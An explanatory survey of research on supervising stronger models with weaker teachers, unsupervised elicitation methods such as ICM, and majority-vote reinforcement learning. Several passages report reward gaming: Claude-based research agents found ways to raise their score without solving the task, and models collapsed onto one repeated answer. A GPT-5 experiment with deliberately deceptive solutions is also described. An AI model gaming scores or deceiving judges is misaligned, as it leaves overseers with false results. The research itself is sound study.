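Burns and colleagues have a partial answer to this problem. They used AlexNet, an early image-recognition model, to teach students built on DINO, a family of models that had learned from pictures without any labels. AlexNet identified 56.6% of the test images correctly. The larger student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, so it recovered 42% of the gap between its teacher and the ceiling (a PGR of 0.42). So a teacher can elicit knowledge that the student did not get from human answers. However, people can label these pictures, and we don't know whether this would work as well for something that no person can recognise.

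People may also be reliable teachers only on easy questions. When the researchers trained models on correct answers to easy chess puzzles, the models did no better on hard puzzles than without training, and sometimes slightly worse. On the language tasks, however, large models trained only on easy examples often did well. Burns and colleagues suggest testing the analogy more directly by having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest available models and seeing whether the results look similar.

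### Teachers on unfamiliar ground

In the original experiments, the teacher learned from the same kind of data that it later labelled, but a human expert may have to judge unfamiliar kinds of data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a radiologist reading scans from a different type of machine.

Researchers trained teacher models on ordinary photographs and had them label distorted ones. For 11 of the 19 types of distortion, the stronger student trained on those labels ended up worse than its teacher. To make the method more robust, the researchers used several teachers and had the student learn how much weight to give each. The student first trained on pictures that all the teachers labelled the same way, then adjusted the weights as training continued. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate teacher,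 even though it was never given the true labels.

On photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, this raised the student's accuracy from 46.8% to 52.8% with three teachers, but correct labels would have raised it to 94.8%. The teachers in the main experiments differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. Human experts who trained at the same medical schools may share more or fewer mistakes than these teachers, and the weights can't correct a mistake that every teacher makes.

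Learning from a weak teacher can also affect other abilities. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student that learned mathematics from a small specialist model improved a lot on science questions, but its score for following instructions fell slightly, from 26.3% to 25.9%. A variant of the method that uses a contrast between models, instead of copying the specialist directly, raised the score to 27.0%.

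### Learning when to trust the teacher

If some of the teacher's labels are harmful, one remedy is to find them and leave them out. Lang and colleagues trained the student to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. If it probably can, it trains on its own answer; otherwise it trains on the teacher's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. On BoolQ, where the confidence loss had made the student worse than its teacher, the student scored 68.6% with this method, a PGR of 0.15. On the science questions the PGR was 0.65, up from 0.46 with ordinary training.

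Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead train a small network, called a trust function, to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether its answer is right. They keep only the labels with the highest scores. For general knowledge, they trained the function on one collection of exam questions and used it on others. In five of eight comparisons, students trained on the trusted labels did about as well as students trained on the same number of correct labels, and in one they did better.

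In chess, the teacher solved only 6.9% of the puzzles, but a large student trained on its trusted labels solved 44.1%, compared with 39.9% when trained on correct labels for randomly chosen puzzles. The trusted labels seem to have worked better mostly because the trust function chose good puzzles to learn from. About 95% of the labels it kept were right, and correcting the rest made little difference to the student's score (43.6%). Using each student as the teacher for a larger one raised the final score to 48.2%.

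The trusted puzzles were easier than average, which helped smaller students but doesn't explain why larger ones improved. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) warns that favoring easy questions can do harm in other settings, because removing doubtful labels can leave the student poorly prepared for hard questions. It proposes improving the questions as well as the labels.

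Lang's and Uzunoğlu's methods both still need a related dataset with correct answers, so that researchers can check whether the student or the teacher was right. The trust function carried over well between sets of multiple-choice questions, but became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. How useful the trust function is on a task without answers therefore depends on having a similar task with known answers.

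### Nine Claude agents try to raise the score

By 2026 researchers had proposed many such techniques, and testing them took a lot of work. In April of that year, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) described an attempt to give this work to AI agents. The student's task was to predict which of two chatbot replies is better, much like the task on which the 2023 methods had done worst. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion.

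Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, including one that elicits the student's knowledge without the teacher's labels. Their best PGR was 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, each with a different, deliberately vague suggestion of where to start. The agents could write code, train models, share findings on a forum, and send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 cumulative hours of work, which cost about $18,000 in total.

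The result is impressive, but the comparison was not quite even, because the people were tuning published methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trains the student first on the half of the labels that the teacher is most confident about, then on all of them with smaller adjustments. This method alone gave a PGR of 0.68.

Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong:

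1. Ask the untrained student which reply is better, using several wordings and both orders of the replies, and record how strongly it leans each way.
2. Estimate how reliable the teacher is on each type of example. The clues include the teacher's confidence, how steady the student's opinion is, and whether the two agree.
3. Combine the two opinions, giving the teacher's label less weight where it seems unreliable.
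4. Train the student on the combined labels.
5. Use the trained student's opinions to repeat the estimate, and go through the last steps again.

Suppose the student gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, and the teacher picks B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on such examples, the combined probability for A is 0.7 × 0.4 / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), or 61%, so A is still more likely to be better. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, the probability for A falls to 21%. The method estimates these reliabilities from the pattern of the two models' predictions, without correct labels, so it can go wrong if the student's initial predictions are poor.

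### From chat to mathematics, code and a production model

The agents had found their methods by repeatedly checking scores on one chat task, so the researchers tried two of the best methods on tasks that the agents had not worked on. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code for the best method. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. According to Wen and colleagues, it relied heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much weaker on code.

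The researchers also tried the five-step method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and its own preference data. The score rose by 0.5 points, within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of asking for those preferences was too simple, since the model answered only "A" or "B" without reasoning first. They tried only one method, so we don't yet know whether any of the agents' discoveries help a large commercial model.

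The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, some of which bypassed the teacher. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught, and Wen and colleagues recommend testing agents' ideas on completely new datasets. The 0.97 came from the chat test, where the agents could submit answers as often as they liked and keep whatever scored well, so the results on mathematics and code are better evidence.

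### Where the correct labels come in

Computing PGR requires correct labels, both to train the ceiling model and to test all three models. Tasks that nobody can do have no such labels, so nobody can compute PGR on the tasks that weak-to-strong training is for. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they checked their methods against correct answers many times while developing them. As a precaution, they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

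The agents depended on correct labels even more. Wen and colleagues removed the labels from the agents' workspaces, but the server used them to compute every score. Without those scores, the agents could still have invented the same methods, but would have had much more trouble telling which ones worked. If the best method is as likely to fail on a new task as the second-best was on code, its PGR on chat is weak evidence that it will work on that task.

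Wen and colleagues call a problem "outcome-gradable" if measuring the result can determine whether an attempt succeeded. Improving PGR on a dataset with known answers is outcome-gradable. Much of alignment research is not, because it is hard to measure things like whether someone has chosen the right research question. Anthropic made a similar distinction in August 2026, when it had agents work on faults such as deception, for which benchmarks exist. It acknowledged that its measurements of these faults were only proxies for real misbehaviour.

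The hope is to bootstrap from problems of the first kind to the rest. If agents discover a weak-to-strong method that works across many subjects, developers could use it to train models to judge work that people find hard to grade. Anthropic's example is scoping a research project. Human researchers would judge project plans imperfectly, and the method would draw out better judgement from the model.

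As with any stand-in task, success may not carry over to tasks without answers. A model trained on researchers' judgements of project plans might learn what makes a plan good or just what researchers tend to like. Learning what researchers like would match the training labels better, and there would be no correct labels to check the model against.

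## Internal Coherence Maximization: labels generated by the model itself

In weak-to-strong training, the teacher's labels seem to work mostly by drawing out an ability the student already has, so the teacher may not be necessary. Unsupervised elicitation tries to draw a skill or concept out of a base model without labels.

A base model is trained on a lot of text in which people call solutions wrong, claims false and replies unhelpful, and an internal notion of correctness, truth and helpfulness would help it predict such text. But a base model responds to a question by just continuing the text, so its answers may not reflect what it has learned. When asked directly, Llama 3 base models scored between 48% and 60% on three true-or-false tasks, although they were capable of much higher scores.

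### Contrast-consistent search

In 2022, Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), an early method of this kind that reads a model's internal activity instead of its replies. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and recorded the activity both times. They then subtracted the average activity for each word to reduce the effect of the word itself, and trained a probe to give the two versions opposite and confident scores. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 meet both requirements. Scores of 0.9 and 0.8 are inconsistent because "yes" and "no" can't both be right, and two scores of 0.5 are consistent but don't favor either answer.

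Truth fits the pattern, since "yes" and "no" can't both be correct, but other properties fit it too. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which the prompt mentioned a character's opinion, and CCS could end up detecting whether a statement agreed with the character instead of whether it was true. CCS also doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so researchers usually try both and report the better result, but they need correct answers to tell which is better.

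### The score

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It looks for a set of labels that fit together according to the base model, then trains the model on them. The score of a labelled dataset *D* is

*U*(*D*) = α · *P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*)

*P* measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. For each example *x* with label *y*, the model sees the rest of the labelled examples and gives a probability to *y*. *P* is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

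*P*(*D*) = Σ log *p*(*y* | *x*, all the other labelled examples)

A label adds 0 to *P* if the model gives it a probability of 100%, −0.69 at 50%, and −2.30 at 10%. *P* is therefore highest when the labels follow a pattern that the model recognises.

*I* counts contradictions, using a simple rule that people provide. For example, two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be true, and neither can "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". The constant α, which Wen and colleagues initially set to 50, determines how much predictability matters compared with contradictions.

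Without *I*, the search can score well by giving every example the same label, because a model that has just read a long list of "true" labels will confidently predict another "true". When Wen and colleagues removed *I*, the search almost always did this on a task of comparing chatbot replies, but rarely on a task about common misconceptions.

### The search on four sums

A dataset of 2,000 true-or-false claims has 2^2000 possible sets of labels, far too many to try. ICM builds up a good set gradually:

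1. Pick eight examples and label them at random.
2. Pick another example, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the rest.
3. If two labels now contradict each other, try every consistent combination for that pair and use the one with the highest *U*.
4. Keep the changes if *U* has risen. If it has fallen, keep them only some of the time.

Suppose the dataset has four claims: 5 + 5 = 8, 3 + 4 = 7, 5 + 5 = 10 and 3 + 4 = 9. The search starts with two random labels instead of eight, marking the first two claims as true. The model gives these labels probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, so *P* is −2.30.

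The search then picks 5 + 5 = 10, and the model labels it true. This contradicts the label on 5 + 5 = 8, so the search compares the three consistent ways of labelling the pair. With some made-up but reasonable probabilities, the result might be:

| 5 + 5 = 8 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 5 + 5 = 10 | Probability of each label given the others | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 | −5.52 |
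| false | true | false | 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 | −2.88 |
| false | true | true | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.32 |

The last row has the highest *U*. The score rises from about −115 to −16, so the search keeps the new labels, which no longer include the random mistake it started with. Because the repair comes before the decision to accept or reject, one correct new label can overturn an older wrong one.

The last statement is 3 + 4 = 9. The model labels it false, which contradicts none of the other labels. If each of the four labels now has a probability of 0.95, *P* is −0.21 and *U* is about −10, so the search keeps this label too.

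A new label often lowers *U* because it adds another negative number to *P*. The search therefore accepts a fall of size Δ with probability e^(−Δ/*T*), where *T* starts at 10 and shrinks over time. With Wen and colleagues' settings, it would accept a fall of 5 about 61% of the time at the first step but only 2% at the thousandth. This lets the search escape poor early choices without undoing good later ones.

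The reversed labels, with 5 + 5 = 8 and 3 + 4 = 9 marked true and the other two false, break no rule either. They score worse only if the model assigns higher probability to labels that mark correct sums true. Apart from the rule against contradictions, everything in the score comes from what the model learned in its original training.

### Results on tasks with known answers

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks for which they had correct labels but did not intend to use them. In GSM8K verification, the model judges whether a solution to a school maths problem is correct. In TruthfulQA, it judges whether an answer to a question is true, and many of the wrong answers are common misconceptions. In Alpaca, it judges which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless. In the fourth task, it guesses which of two blog posts was written by a man.

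| Task | Accuracy after learning from existing labels | CCS | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K verification | 78.1% | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 63.0% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 53.0% | 68.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | not reported | 79.7% |

The existing labels were the correct answers, except on Alpaca, where each came from a single human annotator. The Alpaca test used the majority vote of four people, so the 68.0% figure measures agreement with human opinion. Wen and colleagues write that the results at first seemed "too good to be true". They repeated the experiment with the labels deleted from the file, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model.

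Wen and colleagues also tested whether the tasks were simply easy to learn from bad labels, by changing some of the correct labels at random until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's. The models did clearly worse with these labels in the prompt than with ICM's. This may seem surprising, because random mistakes did less harm than systematic ones in weak-to-strong training. They suspect that ICM's labels work better because they match the model's own understanding of the task.

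The gender task is the closest of the four to a superhuman one. Five freelancers, all native speakers with a lot of experience in reading and writing, were right 60% of the time on 100 test pairs. Wen and colleagues took this as an estimate of human accuracy on the whole test, where ICM reached about 80%. They could score the task only because the bloggers had reported their own gender, and in many tasks nobody already knows the correct answers.

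### Reward models and an assistant

The first version of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, from June 2025, also applied ICM to data that Anthropic had used to train a commercial model. ICM labelled about 6,000 comparisons of chatbot replies. The researchers trained an initial reward model on these labels, used it to label the rest of a collection of nearly 400,000 comparisons, and then trained the final reward model on that collection. The final model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 72.2% for one trained on Anthropic's human labels.

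The researchers then used each reward model to train an assistant from the base model of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In direct comparisons judged by a reward model from another Claude model, the assistant trained without human labels won 60% of the time. But both assistants did far worse than the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer and won 92% of comparisons against the assistant trained on human labels.

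Wen and colleagues later replaced this experiment with one on Claude 4 Sonnet, and the advantage disappeared. With 5,000 comparisons each, the reward model trained on human labels was better on average than ICM's. The two assistants performed equally well overall. ICM's did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code, where the researchers suspect the human labels are especially good. When human labels were scarce, ICM still had an advantage, and its reward model beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6%.

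The later result is stronger evidence because it uses a more capable model and the same model throughout. It suggests that for ordinary assistants, ICM can replace a lot of human labelling with little loss of quality, but may not improve on good human labels.

### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which ICM had to fail. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and had a model write pairs of poems in which only one mentioned it. When the base model had to judge which poem was better, ICM did no better than chance.

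What the model has learned about good poems has nothing to do with the sun. ICM could find a consistent set of labels based on rhythm or imagery, and the score would not penalize them. Wen and colleagues conclude that ICM can only elicit concepts that are "salient", meaning prominent in what the model has already learned.

This limits what developers can use the method for. A company's rule about refunds or a patient's wishes about treatment may be as arbitrary to the model as a preference for the sun, so somebody has to give the model that information. Wen and colleagues suggest that people write the principles and then use ICM to label which replies follow them, but people would still need to check that the model interprets the principles as intended.

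### Simpler methods and a leak

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues examined which parts of ICM account for its performance. They found that a prompt containing a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between asking the base model directly and giving it many correctly labelled examples. Randomly labelled examples still show the model what kind of question it is answering and what form the answer takes.

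Another method, bootstrapping, puts the model's own predictions from one round into the prompt for the next. Combined with a rule against contradictions, it closed 83% to 100% of the gap. Training the model on the resulting labels closed 91% to 99% of the gap to training on correct labels. None of these methods used ICM's score, so the good results may be due more to the tasks than to the search.

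Three of their other findings make the original results less impressive:

- The rule against contradictions on TruthfulQA used the correct labels. It forced all answers to a question with the same true label to share a predicted one. For example, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers to a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. A model that recognised one as wrong had to mark the other three wrong too.
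- The prompts in Wen and colleagues' code ended with a stray space, which makes Llama models more likely to continue with a number. With different prompts, the base model scored about 75% on the gender task when asked directly, so it was already well ahead of the freelancers.
- With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, correct labels raised accuracy by roughly another 10 points. The simple unsupervised methods gained less, and mostly nothing, and some collapsed to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM itself at this size.

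They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to 46% before it had labelled 256 examples. On the gender task, accuracy peaked at 65% and fell to 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched their own. Stopping at peak accuracy would require correct answers, as in weak-to-strong training.

### When something is more prominent than the truth

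The tasks so far were unusually favourable. They had about as many true examples as false ones, every question had an answer, and correctness was probably the most prominent difference between the examples. Canavan and colleagues built datasets that each lacked one of these advantages.

They used bootstrapping instead of ICM, which is slow. They also used CCS and a simpler probe that finds the main direction in which the "yes" and "no" versions of the questions differ. Finally, they tested easy-to-hard generalization, which means training a model on an easy task with known answers in the hope that what it learns carries over to a hard one. The easy task was judging statements about which of two numbers is larger.

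The first challenge was a distraction added to GSM8K. Each question came with two solutions, one of them correct, and the prompt attributed the answer in one of them, chosen at random, to a professor. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points with extra punctuation in one solution, and less than 2 with a change of tense, which fits the idea that a more prominent distraction does more harm.

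Some distractions were already in the data, and the methods mostly found the most prominent concept instead of the one specified in the prompt. One dataset labels statements by politicians and others for both factual accuracy and political leaning. When prompted to judge whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. In a dataset of online comments, most methods prompted to find sexually explicit comments produced labels that matched toxicity as well as or better than sexual explicitness.

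This would be hard to notice without an answer key. Labels based on political leaning can be consistent, and the model can predict each from the others, so ICM would give them a high score too.

### Unbalanced data and questions without answers

The second challenge was a lopsided training set. Someone looking for malicious computer commands may have thousands of safe examples and almost no malicious ones. Canavan and colleagues measured how often a method gave a safe sequence of commands a better score than a malicious one; guessing would score 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that relied on them scored above 0.75. Easy-to-hard generalization, which doesn't use those examples, scored 0.87 with a large model but only 0.67 with a small one.

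*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan et al., 2026), a summary of the work, adds that the methods did poorly even with balanced commands, because of distracting features such as length. Imbalanced data sometimes did no harm on the maths problems, where CCS did about as well or better after training only on incorrect solutions, but significantly worse after training only on correct ones.

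The third challenge mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as a claim about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give the maths solutions high or low scores and the opinions scores in the middle. The metric was the share of the total spread in scores that came from the maths. This share would be 50% if a method treated the two kinds of claim alike, and close to 100% if it gave all the opinions the same middling score. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%, including some that did well on the maths. Bootstrapping ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct.

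This matters for superhuman tasks because some hard questions may have no good answer, or none that the model can work out. Leaving these questions out would require someone to identify them, which may take as much expertise as answering them.

### Ensembles and easy labelled tasks

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they combined 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that at least some would track the truth if the most prominent concept was something else. Second, they added labels from the easy task, either by training one probe on both objectives or by giving more weight to probes that did well on the easy questions.

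Both helped in some cases. Ensembles built from the main directions in the model's activity were the only methods that followed factual accuracy more than political leaning, but they failed to separate explicit comments from toxic ones. No method did well on all three challenges.

The fully unsupervised probes also had help they wouldn't have on a real task, since the researchers used correct answers to decide which end of the scale meant "true". But the study used an artificial mixture of school maths and political opinions, and left out weak-to-strong methods and methods that, like ICM, fine-tune the whole model. So we can't conclude that ICM would have failed in the same places, but its good results on easier data are weak evidence that it would have succeeded.

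### Coherence as a preference for short descriptions

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains why coherence works by describing it as a form of regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions so that a model doesn't just memorise its examples.

One way to measure the coherence of a set of answers is to take the questions in order. The model gives a probability to the first answer, then to the second given the first, then to the third given both, and so on. Coherence is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. ICM's *P* is slightly different because the model predicts each label from all the others rather than only the earlier ones.

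Suppose a model has to name the sauces that someone uses on burgers and fries. It gives a 30% probability to mayonnaise on both, and 17.5% to each of four combinations without mayonnaise, which pair mustard or something else on the burger with ketchup or something else on the fries. Considered separately, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on the burger (35% against 30%), and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on the fries by the same margin. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair, with a coherence of −1.74 in base-2 logarithms, compared with −2.51 for mustard and ketchup.

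An ideal code based on the model's probabilities would need about 1.74 bits to record the first pair and 2.51 bits to record the second. The most coherent set of answers is therefore the one with the shortest description. Answers that follow a common principle take fewer bits to describe than answers with unrelated mistakes, because each unrelated mistake is hard to predict.

Qiu and colleagues prove that short descriptions limit overfitting. If a set of answers takes *L* bits to describe and somebody checks *N* randomly chosen questions, then with probability 1 − δ, its accuracy on those questions differs from its accuracy on all of them by at most

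√((2*L* + log₂ *e* + log₂(1/δ)) / 2*N*)

With 1,000 checked questions and δ at 5%, the limit is 11 percentage points for a 10-bit description and 32 points for a 100-bit one. The paper also shows that description length gives the best worst-case guarantee when it is measured with the model closest to the process that produced the true answers. In practice this is a pretrained model.

The formula includes *N*, so the guarantee requires correct answers, which ICM does not have for its task. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that the model's original training can substitute for them, because it has already fitted the model to a great deal of accurate text. They support this with a heuristic argument and say that they have not compared coherence with other kinds of regularisation.

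Their experiments give some support to the theory. The researchers had GPT-5 write both honest solutions to hard maths problems and wrong ones designed to convince. When a tiny model judged each solution alone, it scored the deceptive ones higher. The honest ones scored higher when the researchers measured how much more probable each group of related solutions was together than separately. This suggests that comparing answers can expose a lie that a weak judge would miss. However, GPT-5 wrote these lies on request, and those of a model trained to deceive might be harder to detect.

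In another experiment, coherence improved while the answers got worse. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific questions and four emotional ones, then repeatedly revised each answer in light of the others. After 2,048 rounds, the scientific answers had taken on the style of the emotional ones. One answer about photosynthesis included the phrase "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues say they picked a setup in which the effect was especially clear.

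### Consistent falsehoods

A set of false answers can be as coherent as the truth. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that unsupervised methods may fail where people's false beliefs are consistent and prominent.

For much of the twentieth century, doctors commonly blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Suppose ICM used a base model trained only on medical texts from before 1980 to label three claims: stress causes most ulcers, bacteria cause most ulcers, and antibiotics cure most ulcers. The labels "true, false, false" and the correct labels, "false, true, true", are both free of contradictions. But the model might predict each label from the other two with a probability of 0.95 in the first set and 0.8 in the second. *P* would then be −0.15 for the first set and −0.67 for the second, so ICM would choose the incorrect first set.

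ICM's score of 90.9% on TruthfulQA, a test full of common misconceptions, does not settle this worry. Part of that score may come from the leak in the rule against contradictions. More importantly, the makers of the test already knew that these beliefs were misconceptions, and so did many of the people whose writing the models learned from. A model can recognise a popular mistake if its training text contains both the mistake and the correction, but that text may not contain a correction when the question is one that no person can answer.

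Qiu and colleagues reply that original training makes most coherent falsehoods improbable, and that false beliefs eventually conflict with new observations. For ICM to succeed, they say, the correct answers must be more coherent than the average set of answers the model would produce. This may not be enough, since ICM looks for the best-scoring set, and a single false set that is more coherent than the correct one would beat it. Ulcers also show the limits of the second reply. Doctors changed their minds because researchers found bacteria in stomach samples and tested antibiotics on patients, and comparing old claims with each other would not have supplied that evidence.

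Rewarding a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers carries the same risk. Contradictions are more useful for finding errors. Two contradictory answers can't both be right, so researchers can use contradictions to test a model even when they don't know which answer is wrong.

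## Majority-vote reinforcement learning: rewarding the most common answer

Internal Coherence Maximization looks for labels that fit together across a whole dataset. A cheaper method is to ask a model the same question many times and treat its most common answer as correct. There are many ways to get a maths problem wrong, so an answer that keeps coming up is often right. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, built a training method on this idea, called test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without seeing their answers:

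1. The model attempts a question 64 times.
2. A program finds the most common final answer.
3. Each attempt that ends in this answer earns a reward of 1, and every other attempt earns 0.
4. Training on half of the attempts makes the rewarded ones more probable, and the updated model then tries again.

The table gives the accuracy of two models before and after this training. AIME and AMC are American school mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a set of competition-style problems, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions.

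| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9% → 40.2% | 4.6% → 10.0% |
| AMC | 35.6% → 68.1% | 23.3% → 32.3% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% → 83.4% | 48.6% → 63.7% |
| GPQA | 29.1% → 27.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

On MATH-500, the Qwen model did almost as well with majority-vote training as when Zuo and colleagues trained it on the test's correct answers. It also did better than its own majority votes from before training, which were right on 66.4% of the problems. It could pass that score because each round used attempts from the updated model, so the votes improved during training. Gains were similar in the later *CoRE* (2026), where majority-vote training raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 points across 42 combinations of models and tests.

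The gains were smaller on harder problems. When Zuo and colleagues divided MATH-500 into five levels of difficulty, a smaller Qwen model gained 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest. They think the model had too little knowledge to learn from its own votes on the hardest problems, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to use the method on questions no person can answer.

On AIME 2024, the most common answer was at first right on only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose 100 attempts include 17 with the same wrong answer, 5 with the right answer, and 78 with various other wrong answers. The vote picks the wrong answer, but the 78 still correctly get a reward of 0, so 78 of the 100 rewards are correct. The 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because the untrained model got about 87% of its attempts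 wrong. A rule that gave every attempt a reward of 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing.

### How the most common answer takes over

He and colleagues worked out mathematically what happens as this training continues. They assume that each update maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far the new model has moved from the old one. Such an update multiplies the probability of every attempt by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Before rescaling, the probability of an attempt that earns 0 stays the same, and the probability of an attempt that earns 1 is multiplied by *k* = e^(1/β).

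Let *p* be the probability that the model gives the most common answer, and *p*′ the same probability after the update. Then

*p*′ = *pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*)

Suppose *k* is 2, the most common answer is wrong and starts at 40%, and the right answer starts at 35%.

| Full updates | Most common answer (wrong) | Right answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 57% | 25% | 18% |
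| 2 | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| 3 | 84% | 9% | 7% |

The right answer starts out nearly as common as the wrong majority answer, but its probability falls at the same rate as those of the other unrewarded answers. He et al. call this sharpening, because it concentrates probability on the answer the model already favoured. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had similarly found that majority-vote rewards push the probability of the most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

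In real training, each step moves the model only part of the way to *p*′. He and colleagues trained a model on single problems, with 1,024 attempts per vote. On one problem, the most common answer's share rose from 13% to 39% after 10 steps, 91% after 20 and 99.8% after 50.

The calculation assumes that the same answer wins every vote. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates errors that occur because the model's most probable answer is wrong from errors that occur because a different answer wins in an unlucky sample. In the example, the right answer would win the first vote about 30% of the time with 64 attempts, but only about 3% with 1,024. A larger sample therefore makes the vote match the model's most probable answer more often, which doesn't help when that answer is wrong.

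To test how often training corrects a model's answers, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model, on 25 maths problems, one at a time. They rewarded confidence instead of agreement, but their theory predicts that both rewards cause sharpening. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

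### The rise and fall

He and colleagues then trained the same model by majority vote on DAPO-17k, a collection of about 17,000 maths problems, and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first it did as well as a copy trained on the true answers, and sometimes better. Then its test scores fell while the reward it earned from its own votes kept rising.

The researchers tried to prevent this by adjusting four settings, including how much randomness the model used and how many attempts it made per problem. Nearly all the combinations eventually failed. With 32 attempts per problem, training collapsed within 180 steps, while with eight it lasted for a full pass through the data. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes. The larger Qwen3-4B-Base became unstable sooner than the 1.7B version.

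Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had found the same pattern with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On the DAPO problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model then produced nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Giving the same answer every time maximizes a reward based only on agreement.

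The model may even work out the right answer and then discard it. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives the example of a question about how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water. The model correctly calculated 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. Because all its other attempts also gave 0, every attempt earned the full reward.

Some changes to the method delay the collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) rewords each question and uses the vote on one version to reward answers to the other, which kept training stable where ordinary voting failed. Shafayat and colleagues got good results by training only on the third of the problems where the model's votes agreed most. They also took all the votes from the original model before training, so that the labels couldn't drift, and this made training more stable without lowering accuracy. However, measurements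 in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) suggest that such frozen labels push the model much less in the direction that true answers would.

### Five rewards and how they fail

Majority voting is one of several intrinsic rewards, which depend only on the model's own outputs and probabilities. A study by He and colleagues compared five of these rewards on the same model and problems.

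| Reward | What earns a high reward | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreeing with the most common answer | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Self-certainty | Predictions far from an even spread over all possible next words | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole output | Answers became too short |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next word | Text became repetitive |
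| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability for the words chosen | Text became repetitive |

The probability reward multiplies the probabilities of all the words, so every extra word lowers it. If each word has a probability of 90%, a ten-word output has a probability of 35% and a hundred-word output 0.003%. The entropy rewards average over the words instead, so short answers lose this advantage. But a model can raise the average by repeating itself, because a phrase it has already written several times is easy to predict.

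### Why small datasets are safer

Training was more stable with fewer problems. He and colleagues trained the model for 600 steps on subsets of 32 to 16,384 DAPO problems. It stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. This helps explain the good results of Zuo and colleagues, since AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

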